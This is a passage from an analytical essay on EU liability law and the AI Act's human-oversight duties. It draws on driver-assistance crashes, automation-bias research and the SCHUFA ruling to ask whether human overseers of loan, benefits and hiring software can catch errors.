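The directive's rule on shared fault would have made a large difference in Key Largo, where Tesla owed the victims only its 33% share of their compensatory damages. A manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced because someone else also contributed to the harm. If the Tesla was defective, the company would have owed the victims their full loss and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee under national law. But the directive gives no right to punitive damages, and European courts usually award much less than American juries.

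The law helps an injured supervising driver less, because courts may reduce or remove the manufacturer's liability if the injured person was also at fault. If a driver died while playing a game on his phone, his family could get no compensation from the manufacturer, as in much of the United States.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If the victim has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume one if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 14 applies, a patient injured by an AI medical device might therefore be able to cite a breach of it in a claim against the manufacturer. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

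But the directive covers only death, injury, and damage to property or data. It does not compensate someone who wrongly loses a loan or a job, which is the usual harm from many Annex III systems. It also does not make the bank liable merely for using the software, or the loan officer liable for overseeing it badly. Claims against them depend on national law, which usually requires proof of fault.

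In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a deployer's failure to monitor a high-risk system as instructed caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement among the legislators.

Even that directive would have done little for the loan applicant. According to its preamble, it did not need to cover harm from a human decision when the AI had only given advice, because the victim could trace the harm to the person who decided, in this case the loan officer.

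## Testing the AI Act's oversight duties against the crash evidence

If a loan officer may have to answer for a bad decision, it matters whether the five abilities in Article 14(4) would help the officer catch it. The crashes are a useful test because several of the drivers had most of these abilities and still crashed.

### Understanding the system's limits

The AI Act requires that overseers be able to understand what a system can't do and detect when it goes wrong. The Mountain View driver knew the relevant limit from experience. He had already corrected the same steering error at least twice, but he still missed the one that killed him. In the test-track experiment, too, some drivers hit the obstacle even though the researchers had explained the system's limits.

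Drivers oversee a system less well when they don't know its limits, and Ford's manual omitted an important one. The requirement to explain those limits is therefore worth having, but explaining them is easier than the rest of oversight.

Detecting anomalies is harder, because the signs may not be visible to the overseer. In Tempe, the software repeatedly reclassified Elaine Herzberg, which was a good sign that something was wrong, but Uber had not designed it to alert Rafaela Vasquez when this happened. A provider of loan software could do better by flagging any application whose score changes sharply after a minor edit.

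### Awareness of automation bias

George McGee said he knew that he had to stop the car himself, but knowing this did not prevent the crash. Awareness of automation bias differs slightly from knowing the duty, because it means knowing that you are likely to neglect it. There is no evidence that anyone had warned McGee of that risk.

Such a warning might not have helped much. People went on missing rare hazards even after researchers told them about this tendency. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) reviews 41 policy documents, including laws and guidelines, along with research on whether people can provide the oversight these documents call for. It reports that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the system.

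The Act may also give this duty to the wrong company, or at least to only one of the companies that should have it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the provider must enable awareness of the bias, while the deployer controls many of its causes, including workload, training and the working environment. The software company designs the loan officer's screen, but the bank decides how many applications the officer must process. Uber was both provider and deployer in Tempe, and its decisions as an employer, such as removing the second operator, probably contributed at least as much to Vasquez's inattention as its software did.

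Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty, because Article 26 requires them to give overseers the necessary training and support. They also argue that a simple notice about automation bias should not satisfy Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective. Both readings are sensible, but they would be hard to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind and a single wrong decision is rarely enough to prove automation bias. An authority would probably need experts to examine the working conditions and records, such as how long the overseer spent on each file.

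Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the EU's technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. The strongest objection is that this research is unsettled, so a duty to follow it could be almost as vague as a duty to raise awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that warnings can also backfire by leading overseers to reject correct outputs.

### Interpreting the output

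In Key Largo, Autopilot's last alert did not tell the driver what was wrong. But the system was most misleading in these crashes when it gave no alert, which a driver can easily take to mean that the road is clear. A loan officer could make the same mistake when a score comes without a warning only because the software had too little data to detect a problem.

Providers may try to solve this by explaining each output. Ben Green cites studies in which explanations did not help people use an algorithm's predictions better, and others in which explanations made people trust wrong predictions more. One study found that people were less able to detect and correct a model's errors when the model was more transparent. An explanation is more likely to help if it identifies something for the officer to check, such as an income figure that doesn't match the payslip.

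### Overriding the output and stopping the system

Every driver in these crashes could override the car by braking or steering. Working controls are essential, but they did not help drivers who had not noticed the hazard.

People can also use an override to make things worse, as McGee did when he pressed the accelerator to exceed Autopilot's speed limit. Ben Green describes a similar problem in American courts that use software to predict defendants' risk. Judges in several places frequently overrode recommendations to release people before trial, which raised detention rates. Some judges may have had good reasons, since the software ignores things that they must consider. But judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

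The Act's requirement that a system stop in a safe state is easier to meet in an office than on a motorway, where a stopped car is a hazard. A bank can switch off its loan software and let applications wait. This works only if the bank still has enough people who can assess loans without the software.

### Checking that the overseer is paying attention

Article 14(4) does not require employers to monitor their overseers, but many will want evidence that oversight is taking place. The San Antonio crash shows that data from a monitoring system can be poor evidence, because Ford's system rated the driver as attentive while he was mostly looking at a screen.

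A bank might record how long each file stays open, whether the officer scrolls to the end and how often they disagree with the score. Each measure has the same weakness as steering force. An officer under pressure can leave a file open while making coffee, and even an honest officer can read a whole file without asking whether the score is right. The records can help identify officers who obviously aren't checking, but they can't show that the others would catch a mistake.

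### Where the comparison with driving fails

The most obvious difference from driving is the time available. A benefits officer usually has minutes or days to decide, and a radiologist can compare a scan with an earlier one or ask a colleague. Their work has no equivalent to the stopping-distance calculations.

An officer also has to decide every case, whereas a driver can go an hour without having to correct the car. That should help, because people in the classic monitoring experiment detected failures well when monitoring was their only task. The employer can also require the officer to record a preliminary decision before seeing the software's recommendation. Ben Green considers this promising, and a driver supervising a moving car can't do anything like it.

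In other ways the officer's job is harder. A driver who looks up can see a concrete barrier, and nobody disputes that the car should miss it. But a bank that refuses a good borrower may never find out, because the borrower never gets the chance to repay. Sometimes it isn't clear what would count as a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which software selects four of ten men and three of ten women for interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's 80% minimum for fairness, but the employer might reasonably think that a difference of one person proves very little. The overseer has to consider discrimination law as well as the provider's threshold.

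Unnecessary interventions also tend to do more harm in an office. A driver who takes over unnecessarily usually loses nothing, but an officer who overrides a correct decision may take a benefit away from someone entitled to it. Officers' managers may also want cases decided quickly and may question anyone who disagrees with expensive new software. Private drivers face no such pressure, though Vasquez, as an employee, worked to her company's rules.

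Rare errors make oversight harder in both settings. If the software is nearly always right, the overseer will nearly always be right to agree with it and will get little practice at spotting mistakes.

### A caseload example

Suppose a benefits office uses software that gets 2% of its decisions wrong, so 10,000 cases contain 200 wrong decisions. An officer spends seven hours a day on these cases, and the table compares several ways of using that time. The figures are invented, but they show how the result depends on the caseload.

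| How the officer checks | Cases per day | Share of wrong decisions caught | Correct decisions wrongly changed | Wrong decisions left per 10,000 cases | Working days needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | – | – | 200 | 0 |
| 2 minutes on every case | 210 | 10% | 0.2% | 200 | 48 |
| 7 minutes on every case | 60 | 50% | 1% | 198 | 167 |
| 21 minutes on every case | 20 | 80% | 0.5% | 89 | 500 |
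| 21 minutes on the riskiest tenth | 20 | 80% of those in the files checked | 0.5% of those in the files checked | 108 | 50 |

In a seven-minute check, the officer catches half of the wrong decisions but also wrongly changes 98 of the 9,800 correct ones. That leaves 198 wrong decisions, compared with 200 without the check. This assumes that seven minutes is long enough to start doubting a decision but too short to resolve the doubt. If the officer wrongly changed only 0.2% of the correct decisions, about 120 wrong decisions would remain.

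There is a simple rule behind this. Checking reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

*error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − error rate) × share of correct decisions wrongly changed*

At a 2% error rate, correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so the officer reduces errors overall only if they are more than 49 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a correct one. At a 20% error rate, that threshold falls to four times. Human checks are therefore most likely to help when the software is poor, but the office probably shouldn't be using such software.

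The last row is the most encouraging, and it assumes that the office can identify a tenth of cases that contains 60% of the wrong decisions. Checking those cases thoroughly takes about as long as glancing at every case and nearly halves the errors, but it leaves the other 9,000 cases unchecked.

The count also gives every mistake equal weight. An office might reasonably accept more overpayments to avoid leaving a family without money for food. It could have officers check only refusals, though they would then miss payments to people who don't qualify.

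### Professionals overseeing a biased AI

European Commission researchers have tested how professionals use biased AI recommendations. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay, so the researchers could pay the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant had performed.

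About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected the applicant's grade.

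The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI. Without AI, they favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, but the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, and those with the AI earned no more than those without it. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice. Article 14 names the opposite bias, overreliance, and warning people about that might make algorithm aversion worse.

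Human review may have helped, since professionals who often ignored the generic AI presumably discriminated less than it would have alone. But they gave up much of its accuracy and still let some of its bias through. The experiment was limited because the professionals had a financial reason to favour accuracy over fairness, and they faced neither a real applicant's complaint nor a discrimination claim. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An employer could provide that guidance and also tell staff whether their past decisions had turned out well.

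There is also evidence that oversight can work. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a score that predicts a child's risk of being removed from home to help decide which reports to investigate. Ben Green cites a 2020 evaluation which found that staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors. He regards this as an exception to most of the research, but it is valuable because the staff were trained and doing their real jobs. It suggests that people can catch errors when they have relevant information of their own and the authority to use it.

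### When the human step follows a score

EU law already addresses cases where a human adds little to an automated decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions significantly affect them. An obvious way around this rule is to have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

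The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the underlying data. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the details as trade secrets and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

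The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not explain it because it lacked the information. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless a GDPR exception applies, such as a national law that authorises it with suitable safeguards.

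The Court examined what the human step contributed and did not treat the person's formal power to say no as decisive. This is a better test than asking only whether a driver had a brake pedal. The ruling also places duties on the company that produced the score.

However, the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores, and did not decide how much a bank employee would have to do for the decision to stop being automated (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a company could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. A bank could train its officers, give them authority and warn them about automation bias, but if they nearly always followed the score, a court might still treat the score as the decision.

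SCHUFA's side can reasonably reply that frequent agreement doesn't prove that nobody is checking. If software is right 98% of the time, a perfect overseer will agree with it 98% of the time, and someone who approves everything will agree 100% of the time. Ben Green similarly criticizes official guidance that treats too much agreement as a sign of automation, because it encourages people to override decisions more often, which doesn't necessarily make the decisions better.

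The ruling also complicates the most efficient option in the caseload example. If officers check only the riskiest tenth of cases, the other decisions are plainly automated and need an exception under the GDPR. An office might therefore prefer to have officers look quickly at every case, even though this catches fewer errors and may not satisfy the Court either.

### Accountability and fairness

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) argues that, besides catching errors, human oversight can make decisions fairer by giving people someone to hold accountable and by bringing empathy into the process. Unlike software, people and companies can compensate a victim and be deterred by penalties. And a teacher who talks to a failing student may discover an undiagnosed learning disability or a sick parent, which a grading system would miss.

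The crashes are a problem for the argument about accountability. Vasquez was accountable, but that did not prevent Herzberg's death, and prosecutors did not charge Uber for its decisions. The law can also hold a company responsible without putting a human overseer in between, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act does. Corrêa and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They call the individual overseer the "last and weakest link" in the chain and want providers and deployers to work together on oversight before anyone uses the system.

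The argument about empathy is stronger, and the crash evidence hardly bears on it, because supervising a driver-assistance system doesn't require compassion. But the argument supports having a person hear the student and make the decision much more than it supports having someone approve 210 grades a day. Ben Green adds that people who see an algorithm's advice tend to give more weight to whatever it emphasises, so even a sympathetic teacher may be less open-minded after seeing the predicted grade.

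### Requiring proof that oversight works

Ben Green would assume that people cannot oversee an algorithm effectively, and would make public bodies prove otherwise before adopting it. They would have to run experiments, preferably with ordinary volunteers first and then with the staff who would use the system, and publish the results and their reasons for using the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. He would let a trustworthy algorithm openly make most decisions that need little discretion, but would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion entirely to people if the algorithm is untrustworthy.

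Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that EU legislators or standards bodies would want to impose the cost on every high-risk system.

Such a test may take less work than it sounds. To estimate the share of wrong decisions its officers catch, to within about ten percentage points, the benefits office would need roughly 100 wrong decisions. At a 2% error rate, that means about 5,000 cases, which ten officers handling 60 cases a day each could finish in less than nine days. The office could use old cases with known answers, so that no claimant would suffer from a mistake. It should also count how many correct decisions the officers change. Car manufacturers can't do this so easily, because dangerous failures on the road are much rarer and a realistic test could kill someone.

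Putting more errors into fewer cases would take less work, but people catch more errors when errors are common, so the test would overstate how many errors the officers catch in practice. Officers may also try harder if they know they are being tested. The office could reduce both problems by mixing a few test cases into ordinary work, at about the real error rate, and continuing after the system is in use. Green also wants continued monitoring, partly because judges' use of algorithms has changed over time.

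The best objection to requiring proof that oversight works is that delay can also harm people. If the software makes fewer mistakes than unaided officers, keeping it out of use until then means more wrong decisions. That is a good reason to compare the software alone, the officers alone and the two together in the same test, but a weak reason to skip the test, since the office would then not know whether its officers were correcting the software's mistakes or adding their own.
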